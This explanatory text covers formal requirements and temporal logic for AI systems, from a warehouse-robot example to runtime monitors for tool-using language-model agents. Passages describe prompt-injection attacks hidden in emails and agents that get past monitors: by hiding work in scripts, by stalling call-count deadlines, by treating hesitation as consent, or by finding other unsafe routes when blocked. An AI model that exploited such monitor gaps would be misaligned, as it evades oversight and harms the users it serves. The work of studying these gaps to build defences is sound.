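# Formal requirements for AI systems: what can and cannot be written in a formal specification language

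## What it means for an agent to satisfy a formal requirement

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact syntax and meaning, of what a system must or must not do. Engineers write formal specifications for integrated circuits and critical software, mainly because a computer can then help check whether the design meets them. The same method applies in principle to AI systems, such as robot controllers, neural networks and language models that operate software tools. Someone restates an ordinary-language requirement as a mathematical condition, and a person or a program then checks whether the system meets that condition. If the restatement is wrong, a system can pass a correct check and still not do what people wanted.

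The running example is a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse where people also work. Its operator wants it to never strike a person, to deliver every parcel, to be available 99.9% of the time, and to be considerate to staff. These are all requirements, meaning things that people want to be true in the world, stated in the words they would normally use. They differ greatly in how well they can be written formally.

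### Agents, environments and runs

The agent is the system whose behaviour is being judged, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) lists hardware, software, humans and the physical world as possible parts of a system's environment. The boundary between agent and environment is partly a choice. An engineer can treat a robot's camera as part of the agent, or as part of the environment that supplies the agent's data, as long as the choice stays fixed during the analysis.

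*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) adapts a definition from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, in which an agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent produces an action y_k, the environment reacts, and the agent receives a perception x_k. The action y_k may depend on the whole history so far, y_1 x_1 … y_(k−1) x_(k−1), so the agent's policy is a function from histories to actions. This definition covers both a hundred lines of hand-written code and a neural network with billions of weights.

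An environment works the other way round, from histories and actions to perceptions, except that it usually allows several reactions to the same action (a person in the aisle may step left or right). Each way in which the exchange can play out gives one run, a complete history of states and actions. Write Runs(A, E) for the set of all runs that agent A can produce in environment E, and let φ (phi) be a condition that any single run either meets or violates. Conditions of this kind are often written in temporal logic, a formal language for what holds always, eventually or until something else. The basic question is now: does agent A in environment E satisfy condition φ? In symbols,

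A, E ⊨ φ if and only if every run in Runs(A, E) meets φ.

A single run that violates the requirement, called a counterexample, shows that the agent does not satisfy it. Requirements about probabilities, or about how several runs compare, need a broader definition of satisfaction, but the question is still whether the agent's behavior meets the requirement.

The relation A, E ⊨ φ covers every attempt the agent could make in the environment, so it is a much stronger claim than a judgement on one run, though the two are easy to confuse. *Veritas* (2026), for example, describes a system that writes automatic graders for language-model agents. Its ingredients are the ones above under other names: a task statement, an initial state of the environment with its files and data, a trajectory of messages and tool calls, and the resulting final state. The system writes the grader before any attempt and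 without seeing a reference solution. The grader returns PASS, FAIL or no verdict, and a PASS concerns only one attempt at one task.

An agent that produces new plans and programs as it works is harder to characterise than a fixed policy. For such agents, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a "safety envelope": every state reachable under any policy the agent might generate must lie in a set of safe states. The paper acknowledges that checking all those policies directly may be intractable. In a related problem, no agent is given. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, ask whether it is possible to construct an agent that is guaranteed to accomplish a given task in a given environment. If it is not, engineers need not search for one.

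### Why the verdict belongs to the pair

A simplified version of the warehouse has one corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and time runs in ticks. The robot starts in cell 0 with a parcel for cell 5. At the start of each tick, it senses whether the next cell holds a person. If the cell is empty, the robot moves into it; otherwise it waits. Let φ be the condition that the robot and a person never occupy the same cell.

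In the first environment, a few people stand in the corridor and may leave through side doors, but nobody steps in. The robot only enters cells that were empty at the start of the tick, and nobody can join it there, so every run meets φ. The only difference in the second environment is that people may also step into any cell that was empty at the start of the tick. In one possible run, the robot stands in cell 2, senses that cell 3 is empty and moves into it, while a worker steps into cell 3 from the side during the same tick. The condition therefore fails, although the robot's program is the same.

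The delivery requirement also depends on the environment. Even in the first environment, the robot may fail it, because a person who stands in cell 3 forever keeps the robot waiting. If we assume that everyone leaves within ten ticks, the parcel always arrives. A robot that never moves satisfies φ in both environments but delivers nothing. A claim that the robot is safe therefore needs to specify the environment, and a claim that it works needs to specify which requirements it must meet together.

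*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) shows the same dependence in a less artificial setting, a robot that searches a grid for a human. The first proof covers only the robot's internal reasoning. It uses model checking, an exhaustive automatic search through the states that a program can reach, to show that the robot either comes to believe that it sees the human or visits every square. "Believe" here refers to an entry in the program's memory, which could be false. To conclude that the robot *actually* finds the human, one has to assume that the sensors detect humans accurately and that the motor control works correctly. In general, if the program guarantees φ, the environment guarantees ψ, and φ and ψ together imply ξ, then ξ holds. The difficult part is justifying ψ, because it cannot be established by analysing the program.

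### Zave and Jackson's account

Software engineers gave this argument a general form in the 1990s. The standard statement is *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. In Zave's summary, the environment is "the only thing" about requirements, not just the most important thing. For example, a customer who orders a lift control system wants the car to come when somebody presses the button. The customer does not care about the voltage at the motor switch, though it is nearly all the control computer can affect.

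A companion paper by Jackson (1997), *The meaning of requirements*, sorts the statements by grammatical mood. A requirement R is optative: it expresses a wish about the environment. A domain assumption is indicative: it describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. Jackson writes E for these assumptions, while the joint paper writes K, for domain knowledge, and K avoids a clash with the environment itself. The specification S is again a wish, but a restricted one, because it may mention only events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as a sensor signal or a motor command. (This is a narrower use of "specification" than the usual one in formal methods, where the word covers any condition with exact syntax and meaning, including a formal version of R.) The three parts have to fit together as

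K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows by proof from K and S, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's lift shows how such a proof goes. The requirement is that the car rises to a floor and stops there, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. It can only switch the motor and read a sensor. Three facts about the equipment connect these actions to the car's movement. With the motor on and its polarity upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor goes off during a climb, the car rises a further 8 inches before it halts. So the specification can require the machine to switch the motor on, wait until the sensor at the floor comes on, and then switch the motor off. If the machine reacts at once, the car coasts 8 inches from where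 the sensor came on and stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If the brake is replaced by one that needs 12 inches, the car overshoots the floor by 3.75 inches, even though the program still meets its specification.

Zave and Jackson also fixed when the work on requirements is finished, in five conditions that Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes in full:

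1. The customer accepts each requirement in R, and R as a whole expresses everything the customer wants from the project.
2. Each statement in K is true of the environment.
3. The statements in S do not constrain the environment, use no unshared actions or states, and do not refer to the future.
4. A proof shows that K and S entail R.
5. A proof shows that S and K are consistent.

Jureta tests whether all the parts are necessary by removing them one at a time. Without R, any specification compatible with the environment counts as a solution. Without K, engineers could write the specification with no regard to where the machine will operate. The consistency condition is also necessary. Suppose K includes the facts that a person signal will at some point reach the warehouse robot while it is rolling, and that its wheels then need half a second to stop. Suppose S requires the robot to stop within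 a tenth of a second of every signal. K and S cannot both be true. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could validly prove from K and S that the robot never strikes anyone.

The entailment means that if an agent meets S and K holds in its environment, every run it produces meets R. K describes a class of environments, and the guarantee covers only that class. In practice, a verifier works with a mathematical model of the environment, and whether that model is accurate is a separate problem.

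A controller can meet its specification and still violate the requirement if K, the set of assumptions about its environment, is false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives an instructive example, a car with an automatic handbrake that should release exactly when the driver wants to start. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the motor speed rises. The designers assume that the motor speed rises if and only if the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator if and only if the driver wants to start. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, the motor speeds up, and the brake releases although nobody has touched the pedal. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar mistake may have caused the accident of an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that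 the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes.

A requirement can also be clear but impossible for any program to satisfy in its current environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to formalise, but no program can ensure it with conventional lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors do not identify individual passengers. The remedy is to change the environment, for instance by installing more sensors.

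### Verification and validation

Of Zave and Jackson's five conditions, the first two require an informal check that R is what the customer wants and that K is true, and two others require a proof. Engineers call the informal check validation and the proof verification. Avižienis and colleagues define verification as checking whether a system adheres to given properties, and validation as checking the specification itself. Correspondingly, they say a service can fail because it does not comply with its functional specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

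Verification cannot make up for missing validation. If the warehouse operator's engineers formalise "never strike a person" as "never touch a person at more than 0.3 metres per second", a verifier may prove that the robot meets this condition in every run, and the robot may still pin somebody slowly against a shelf. The proof is correct, but it covers a condition that the operator did not mean.

Part of validation is wording a requirement precisely enough to check. NASA guidance on software requirements gives the example "The software shall process data quickly", which nobody can test, and replaces it with a requirement to process 1 GB of satellite data within 10 seconds under normal conditions. The new version is clearly better, but someone still has to define "normal conditions" before a test can fail.

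The individual terms in a formal requirement must also be tied to things in the world. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a short course glossary based on Zave and Jackson's paper, uses the word "designation" for an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to. Terms for events inside a computer mostly have clear meanings already. As Jackson remarks, people may be unsure whether one car has hit another in a traffic incident, but there is no such doubt about whether a key on a keyboard has been pressed, because engineers built the keyboard to exclude it. In the warehouse, "strike" is open to the same kind of doubt as the car collision. For example, it is unclear whether the robot strikes someone if a parcel slides off it onto their foot. A formal text can contain the symbol *strike(robot, person)* without settling this, and the proof will be valid either way.

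### What a system does and how far people can rely on it

Engineers commonly separate functional requirements, which cover what a system is to do, from requirements about how dependably it does it. The robot's function is to deliver parcels. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Their second definition, which is easier to apply, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or severe than is acceptable. They divide dependability into five attributes.

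| Attribute | Meaning in the taxonomy | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | A worker who calls the robot gets one that works |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The robot finishes a round without breaking down |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or the environment | Nobody is injured |
| Integrity | No improper alterations of the system | Nobody raises the speed limit without authority |
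| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | A technician can replace a sensor or update the map |

Security cuts across the list. It combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure.

Two robots can have the same availability but very different reliability. A robot that drops out for one second in every thousand is available 99.9% of the time but breaks down about 86 times a day. Another robot, working round the clock, reaches the same figure with a single stoppage of almost nine hours in a year. The figure also depends on what counts as being unavailable. The taxonomy distinguishes an outage, which a failure causes, from a shutdown, which an authorised person orders. If nightly maintenance counts as unavailability, a 99.9% requirement leaves the operator about a minute and a half a day for it.

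Dependability requirements also refer to the system's environment. Avižienis and colleagues say they should state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for specified classes of faults and a given use environment. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a missing case in the robot's code, and may lie dormant for years. When it becomes active, it produces the error, which is a wrong internal state, such as a map that shows an occupied aisle as empty. The error becomes a failure only if it affects the robot's outward behaviour. A 99.9% guarantee specified for worn wheels and flat batteries may not cover a burst pipe or a malicious employee.

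Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that dependability engineers treat safety as one case of dependability, whereas AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the generally required property and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving it. Two people who agree that a system must be safe may therefore have different properties in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against looking at components alone, because many serious accidents arose from unexpected interactions among parts that each met their own requirements.

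The line between function and dependability is also less firm than the taxonomy suggests. Jackson counts response times, and those safety properties that can be stated precisely in terms of behaviour, as functional requirements. He thinks people leave them out only because they are technically harder to formalise. He would group "never strike a person" with "deliver every parcel", while the taxonomy would file it under safety. The label matters much less than the conflicts that can arise between attributes, such as the one Avižienis and colleagues name between availability and safety. A robot that halts at every doubtful sensor reading protects the staff but quickly uses up its 0.1% of permitted downtime.

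The five attributes do not include considerateness. The closest of Jackson's sample requirements is that an operator interface must be easy to learn, and he thought this was probably not the kind of requirement his paper was about.

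## Requirements about a single run: what must always or eventually happen

Two of the warehouse operator's requirements, that the robot never strikes a person and that it delivers every parcel, concern single runs. Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. If the operator means 99.9% availability as a probability, that requirement does not concern single runs and needs a richer logic than LTL.

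### Always, eventually, next and until

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are statements such as *strike* or *deliver* that are true or false at each step of a run. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine these propositions, and temporal operators relate one step to others.

| Formula | Reading | Holds at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at step i + 1 |
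| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at every step j ≥ i |

A run meets a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Of the temporal operators, only X and U are necessary, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The weak until, φ W ψ, is a useful variant of U that is also true of runs in which ψ never holds, as long as φ holds forever.

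"Never strike a person" becomes

G ¬strike.

In the formula G ¬*strike*, the proposition *strike* is true at the steps where the robot strikes somebody, ¬ negates it, and G requires the negation to hold at every step. Swapping the operators gives ¬G *strike*, which only requires at least one step at which the robot is not striking anyone.

"Deliver every parcel" takes one formula per parcel. For parcel 7 it is

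G (load₇ → F deliver₇).

At every step, if the robot loads parcel 7, it delivers parcel 7 at that step or a later one. Without the outer G, the formula would require delivery only if the robot loaded parcel 7 at step 0. The index 7 is also necessary, as explained below.

### Safety and liveness

A run that violates G ¬strike does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Such a condition is called a safety property, meaning that every run that violates it has a finite opening part whose continuations all violate it too. The term also covers conditions unrelated to injury, such as "no refund before approval".

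The delivery formula, by contrast, can still be met whatever the robot has done in its first million steps, because the robot may deliver parcel 7 at the next one. Such a condition is called a liveness property, which means that every finite opening part of a run can be continued in a way that meets the condition.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every condition on infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Take any condition P, treated as the set of runs that meet it. Let S be the set of runs whose finite opening parts can each be continued to some run in P. Let L contain the runs in P and all runs outside S. The intersection of S and L is then P. S is a safety property because any run outside S has an opening part with no continuation in P, so every continuation of that part is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every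 opening part has a continuation in L. If an opening part has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

For a worked case, suppose the robot must stay out of the loading bay until the gate opens, and the gate must in fact open:

¬enter U open.

The safety part is ¬enter W open, which forbids the robot from entering before the gate opens but allows the gate to stay shut. The liveness part is F open. A run meets the original formula exactly when it meets both. The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. To prove the safety part, an engineer shows that no single step leads from a permitted situation to a forbidden one. To prove the liveness part, the engineer must show that something keeps making progress, in this case the gate, which the robot may not control.

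### What a monitor can detect

A monitor is a program that reads a run step by step while the system produces it. It needs no model of the system. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* that engineers can take a run from a log file, whereas building a model detailed enough for model checking can take many person-months. Because a monitor checks only one run, it can refute A, E ⊨ φ but never establish it.

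At any moment, the monitor has only a finite opening part of the run. It can report a violation only if every continuation violates the formula, and it can confirm the formula only if every continuation satisfies it. It can therefore report a violation of G ¬strike at the first strike, but it can never confirm that formula, however long the driving stays collision-free. It can confirm F deliver₇ once the delivery happens, but it can never report a violation. For G (request → F response), where new requests can always arrive, it can do neither, because any finite record has some continuations that satisfy the formula and others that violate it.

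Language-model agents usually work in sessions that end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against LTL formulas with a meaning adapted to finite runs. If a confirmation must follow each refund, the rule stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is outstanding. At the end of the session the system reminds the agent of anything still open, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent does not comply. The monitor can record the omission, but the refund has already gone out and there was no point at which the monitor could have blocked anything. A warehouse robot that works for years has no convenient end at which to make this check.

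A monitor can also report a detectable violation late. ContrAgent keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy, rewrites it after each event, and reports a violation when the formula simplifies to false. Xiao and colleagues note that these reports are always correct but may come after the violation has become inevitable. For example, no future satisfies F p ∧ G ¬p, but rewriting this formula after each event can keep returning the same formula instead of false.

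A deadline solves the basic problem. The formula F≤n φ means "φ holds now or at one of the next n steps" and is shorthand for φ ∨ X φ ∨ XX φ and so on. If nobody steps into the six-cell corridor and everyone in it has left by tick 10, the robot needs at most five moves from then on, so every run satisfies F≤15 arrive. If tick 15 passes without an arrival, the monitor has detected a violation, and either the program or the assumption about the people is wrong.

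But the operator asked only for every parcel to arrive, so someone has to choose the deadline. A parcel that arrives at tick 16 violates the bounded formula even though it satisfies the operator's request. The choice of unit can also defeat the deadline's purpose. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another monitor for tool calls, whose rule language can require a response "within the next ℓ events". This bound counts tool calls rather than seconds, so an agent that stops making calls never reaches it while its session stays open.

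### Measuring the margin

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so discrete steps and true-or-false propositions describe them poorly. Signal temporal logic replaces the propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals, such as d ≥ 0.5, where d is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest person. It also attaches time intervals to the operators, so G[0,5] means "at all times in the next five seconds".

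In 2010, Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler defined a numerical score for such formulas, called robustness and written ρ. For an inequality d ≥ c, the score at time t is d(t) − c. Negation flips the sign. The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' scores, and the score of an "or" is the larger. G takes the minimum score over its time interval, and F takes the maximum. A positive score means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the signal violates it.

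Suppose the robot logs the following distances while a worker walks past.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| d − 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The rule G[0,5] (d ≥ 0.5) has robustness 0.2, the smallest number in the bottom row. So the robot always stayed at least 20 centimetres farther away than the rule requires, and no sensor error smaller than that would change the verdict.

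The robustness of nested rules is computed the same way. The rule G[0,3] (d < 1 → F[0,2] d ≥ 1.2) requires that whenever somebody is closer than a metre, the distance must reach 1.2 metres within two seconds. The implication is equivalent to "d ≥ 1 or F[0,2] d ≥ 1.2", so its score at each time is the larger of d − 1 and the highest value of d − 1.2 over the following two seconds. At 2 seconds these are −0.1 and 0.3, so the score is 0.3. The scores at 0, 1 and 3 seconds are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so the robustness of the whole rule is the minimum, 0.3.

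These numbers come from the logged samples, and the distance may have been smaller between them. If it can change by up to one metre per second, it could have fallen from 0.9 metres at 2 seconds to 0.3 metres and recovered to 0.7 by 3 seconds, which would break the half-metre rule. With ten samples a second, it could dip at most 5 centimetres below the lower of two neighbouring samples, so a margin of 0.2 metres would be enough to rule out a violation. Scores are also hard to interpret when a rule mixes units, because the minimum of a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second depends on the scales the engineer chose.

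### Conditions that LTL cannot state

LTL cannot express some simple conditions on single runs. Pierre Wolper gave the standard example in 1983, in which p must hold at every even step and may or may not hold at odd steps. In the warehouse, p could mean that the robot broadcasts its position. The obvious formula, p ∧ G (p → XX p), is too strict because it would require a robot that makes one extra broadcast at step 1 to broadcast at every later odd step too.

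No other LTL formula expresses this condition either. Wolper showed that a formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all runs in which p fails exactly once, at some step after step n. But whether such a run meets the condition depends on whether p fails at an odd step, which is allowed, or an even step, which is not. In practice, an engineer can easily express the condition with a regular expression, or in LTL by adding a bit to the robot's state that flips at every step.

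Counting is a more serious obstacle, and it affects the delivery requirement. Without parcel numbers, the formula is G (load → F deliver), but this allows the robot to load two parcels and then make only one delivery. Aiba and colleagues start from the same observation about requests and responses, and separate six conditions that "every request gets a response" could mean. They assume that each step is either a request or a response, and write Y for "at the previous step".

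| Condition | Example | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| One response settles all open requests, and unrequested responses are allowed | A waiter called to a table | G (req → F resp) |
| The same, but without unrequested responses | Acknowledgement of a message sent repeatedly | G (req → F resp) ∧ G (resp → Y req) |
| Each request needs its own response, and extra responses are allowed | A relay that forwards every message at least once | None |
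| Each request needs its own response, with no extras | A vending machine | None |
| No second request while one is open, and extra responses are allowed | A client with a numbered ticket | G (req → X resp) |
| Requests and responses strictly alternate | A light switch | G (req → X resp) ∧ G (resp → Y req) |

The two conditions without a formula require counting open requests, with no upper limit on the count. Every LTL formula corresponds to an automaton with finitely many states. After enough requests, the automaton must be in the same state for two different counts, and from then on it behaves the same way for both. Regular expressions fail for the same reason. Aiba and colleagues express both conditions in CaRet, a logic that can match each call to its return, but they found hardly any tools for it.

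The warehouse operator can avoid the problem in two ways. If the parcels have numbers from a fixed list, the operator can write one formula per number. If the robot holds at most three parcels, an automaton with a few states can keep count. Neither method works for a service that takes anonymous requests without limit, though an ordinary program with a counter can still monitor such a service.

### English sentences with a fixed formula

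Few warehouse managers can confidently read a formula like G (load₇ → F deliver₇). Structured English is easier for them because its sentences look like ordinary requirements, but each has only one formal reading. A well-known example is NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), in which an engineer fills in fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response around the word "shall". Some of the fields are optional. An engineer might write, "When person_ahead, the robot shall within 1 second satisfy stopped." FRET turns this sentence into a temporal formula that other tools can check.

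The fixed reading may still surprise the writer. In FRET, "when" refers to the moment the condition becomes true. The robot must therefore be stationary at some point within a second after a person appears, but it may start moving again while the person is still there. The writer needs another sentence to rule that out.

*Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants* (Garanina, Zyubin and Anureev, 2025) builds the language in the opposite direction, from formula to English. It starts with one LTL formula that has six slots, including a trigger, a reaction, a delay and a release that cancels the obligation. Fixing some slots as constantly true or false shortens both the formula and the English sentence, and the 729 possible combinations reduce to 32 basic ones. An AI assistant drafts the shorter sentences, each of which has a formal meaning because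 it corresponds to a formula.

Their example of a requirement shows how little that guarantees. The requirement is that if hands are under a hand dryer and the dryer is on, the dryer will continue to operate. With H for the hands and D for the dryer being on, the trigger is H ∧ D and the reaction is D. The values that Garanina and colleagues assign to the other slots reduce the formula to G ((H ∧ D) → D). This is true of every possible run, including one where the dryer switches off a moment later with the hands still under it. "Continue" refers to the future, so the formula needed something like X D on the right.

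### Rules for agents that use tools

Language-model agents act mainly through tool calls, and a list of calls with their arguments is a run that a monitor can read. Several groups have therefore built rule languages for them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this complete rule for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
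enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger line makes the rule apply just before any call to the Transfer tool. The check line tests the condition that the recipient is not a family member, with "!" meaning "not". If the condition is true, the enforce line makes the agent pause until the user approves or stops the transfer. A rule can instead end the task, carry out a prescribed action, or have the language model re-examine its plan. In LTL, the rule amounts to G ((transfer ∧ ¬family) → approved), a safety property that the monitor can enforce by intervening before the call.

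The logic here is trivial, and most of the work is in writing *is_to_family_member*, an ordinary function. One function in Wang and colleagues' experiments checks whether code contacts an untrusted website by comparing the address with a list of approved ones. Another uses a list of objects that a household robot may pour water onto.

AgentSpec's rules mostly concern the call that the agent is about to make. Its successors put more weight on history. ContrAgent can state that an agent may issue a refund only after a policy check:

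(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund.

This is the weak until again, ¬refund W check. Each call in a violating run may be legitimate on its own, with only the order wrong. It is also easy to get the order wrong in the formula. Xiao and colleagues list a rule that an agent which has read untrusted content must obtain a new confirmation before it sends anything. Their formula has the same form as the refund rule, with *send* in place of *refund* and *confirm* in place of *check*, and does not mention reading. An agent that obtains a confirmation, then reads a malicious email, then sends a message would satisfy it. The formula G (read → (¬send W confirm)) matches the English rule because it restarts the obligation at each reading.

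Rules about history often have to refer to the same object twice. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, in which a rule can require that before the agent reads file f₁ it must have opened a file f₂ with f₁ = f₂. Li and colleagues show why this matters with a driving-perception task. The policy required the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but the agent used the estimate to compute a mask of moving objects and then validated the mask. A rule that required only some validation before the hand-off would have passed this run, but VIGIL's rule fails it because it ties the validation to the particular artefact.

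The reported results are good, and the cost in completed tasks is mostly small.

| System and test | Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot tasks | Hazardous instructions carried out, by category | Up to 79% | 0% |
| | Safe tasks completed | 59% | 54% |
| Agent-C, ordinary retail requests with GPT-5 | Runs that conform to the policy | 92% | 100% |
| | Tasks completed in conformity with the policy | 71% | 74% |
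| ContrAgent, seven customer-service domains | Forbidden requests correctly blocked | 32% | 98% |
| | Permitted requests completed | 91% | 90% |

In the ContrAgent test, putting the procedure into the agent's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden requests, but only 64% of permitted requests succeeded. Using a second language model to judge every call blocked 98% of forbidden requests, but the agent completed just 24% of permitted ones. Explicit rules avoided most of this overblocking.

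Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe code executions, but in their results the rules flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 cases in which the agent set out to run code after a risky instruction. The share exceeds 90% only if two categories are excluded. In those categories, inspection showed that the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The inspectors also let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless.

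Agent-C scores 100% almost by construction, because it refuses every call that would break an encoded rule. The score measures conformity with the formulas, which may be looser than the policy. For example, one retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card". It does not check whether the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool might.

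There is also evidence that agents can get little useful work done when their bad calls are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one in which enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. This was a single study on one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. ContrAgent did much better on different tasks, perhaps partly because it tells a blocked agent which step is missing.

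### The content of messages

A rule over tool calls can check which tools the agent uses, in what order, how often and with which arguments. For example, it can require that an email's recipient belongs to the company and that the text does not match a forbidden pattern. But it cannot check what the text means. A pattern that catches the salary "84,000" will miss "eighty-four thousand", and no such pattern can determine whether a message is misleading or cruel.

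ContrAgent's failures closely match this distinction on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that the agent reads. With rules written without knowledge of the attacks, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, for example, it put the attacker's text into its reply to the user. In the other 18%, it made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

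Computation can be hidden in the same way. VIGIL works from a record of tool calls, so when an agent runs a script, the record leaves out whatever the script does internally, unless that produces another tool call.

The difficulty remains even when a rule seems to cover the conversation. Many customer-service policies require the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. Kamath and colleagues handle this by adding a tool called *action_confirmed* that only records the approval, so that a rule can require this call before the change. The sequence of the two calls is then easy to enforce. But if the customer writes "let me think about it" and the agent takes that as a yes, it calls *action_confirmed* and changes the order, which satisfies the rule even though the customer hasn't consented.

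## Requirements about probabilities and about several runs at once

The warehouse operator wants the robot to be available 99.9% of the time. Suppose that figure is an average over all shifts, and that the operator also wants the system to leak no private data about the staff. Then nobody can judge either requirement from one run.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use response times to explain the difficulty. "The mean response time in each run is less than one second" is a condition on single runs, because each run passes or fails by itself. "The mean response time over all runs is less than one second" depends on the whole set of runs, because it allows a slow run if slow runs are rare, and a single run cannot show how rare they are. No finite set of recorded runs can refute this second condition, since further runs with many quick responses could still bring the mean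 down.

Availability requirements have the same two readings. If the robot must be up for 99.9% of every eight-hour shift, it may be down for at most about 29 seconds per shift, and we can check whether it complied from the log of that shift. If the 99.9% is an average over shifts, whether the robot complies depends on the probability of each run, which is not part of the set Runs(A, E).

A leak can't be detected from a single run for another reason. Suppose a public screen shows that the robot is taking the long way round. This reveals something about a worker's medical file if the robot would have taken another route with a different file. Checking this requires comparing the run with one in which the file is different.

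### Markov chains and decision processes

A Markov chain supplies the missing probabilities. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each state at the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state. The probability of a finite sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

A simple chain for the robot has three states and a step of one minute.

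| From | To working | To stalled | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Stalled | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Broken | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A stall lasts one minute. The robot clears nine stalls in ten by itself, and the rest become breakdowns, which take a technician ten minutes on average to repair.

Some choices have no known probability, such as whether a passing worker will interfere with a stalled robot. A Markov decision process models such a choice as a set of possible actions in a state, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, and once it is fixed, the process behaves like a Markov chain.

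Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses requirements on both kinds of model. Its central formula, P≥p [ψ], holds in a state if the runs that start there meet the temporal condition ψ with probability at least p. On a decision process, the bound must hold under every policy, so a checker computes the lowest probability over all policies. An extension, PCTL*, allows any LTL formula inside the brackets.

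Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* that probability 1 is weaker than "every run". The robot's chain satisfies P≥1 [F broken], because the risk of a breakdown never goes away and the robot runs forever. A run in which it never breaks down is still possible, but has probability 0.

### Availability and reliability on the robot's chain

Basic PCTL has no operator for long-run averages. PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, provides one, written S for "steady state". The operator's requirement becomes

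S≥0.999 [working].

Let w, s and b be the long-run shares of time the robot spends working, stalled and broken. In the long run, the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it. It enters the stalled state only from the working state and leaves after one step, so s = 0.0005w. It enters the broken state at rate 0.1s and leaves at rate 0.1b, so b = s. The three shares add up to 1, so w = 1/1.001 ≈ 0.999001. The robot meets the requirement by one part in a million, and would miss it if repairs took eleven minutes on average.

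Reliability concerns uninterrupted service instead. The requirement that the robot gets through an eight-hour shift without a breakdown, with a probability of at least 95%, is

P≥0.95 [G≤480 ¬broken].

A working robot breaks down when it stalls and then fails to clear the stall. The probability of this is 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 for each minute of work, so the probability of getting through 480 minutes without a breakdown is about (1 − 0.00005)^480 ≈ 0.976, and the formula holds.

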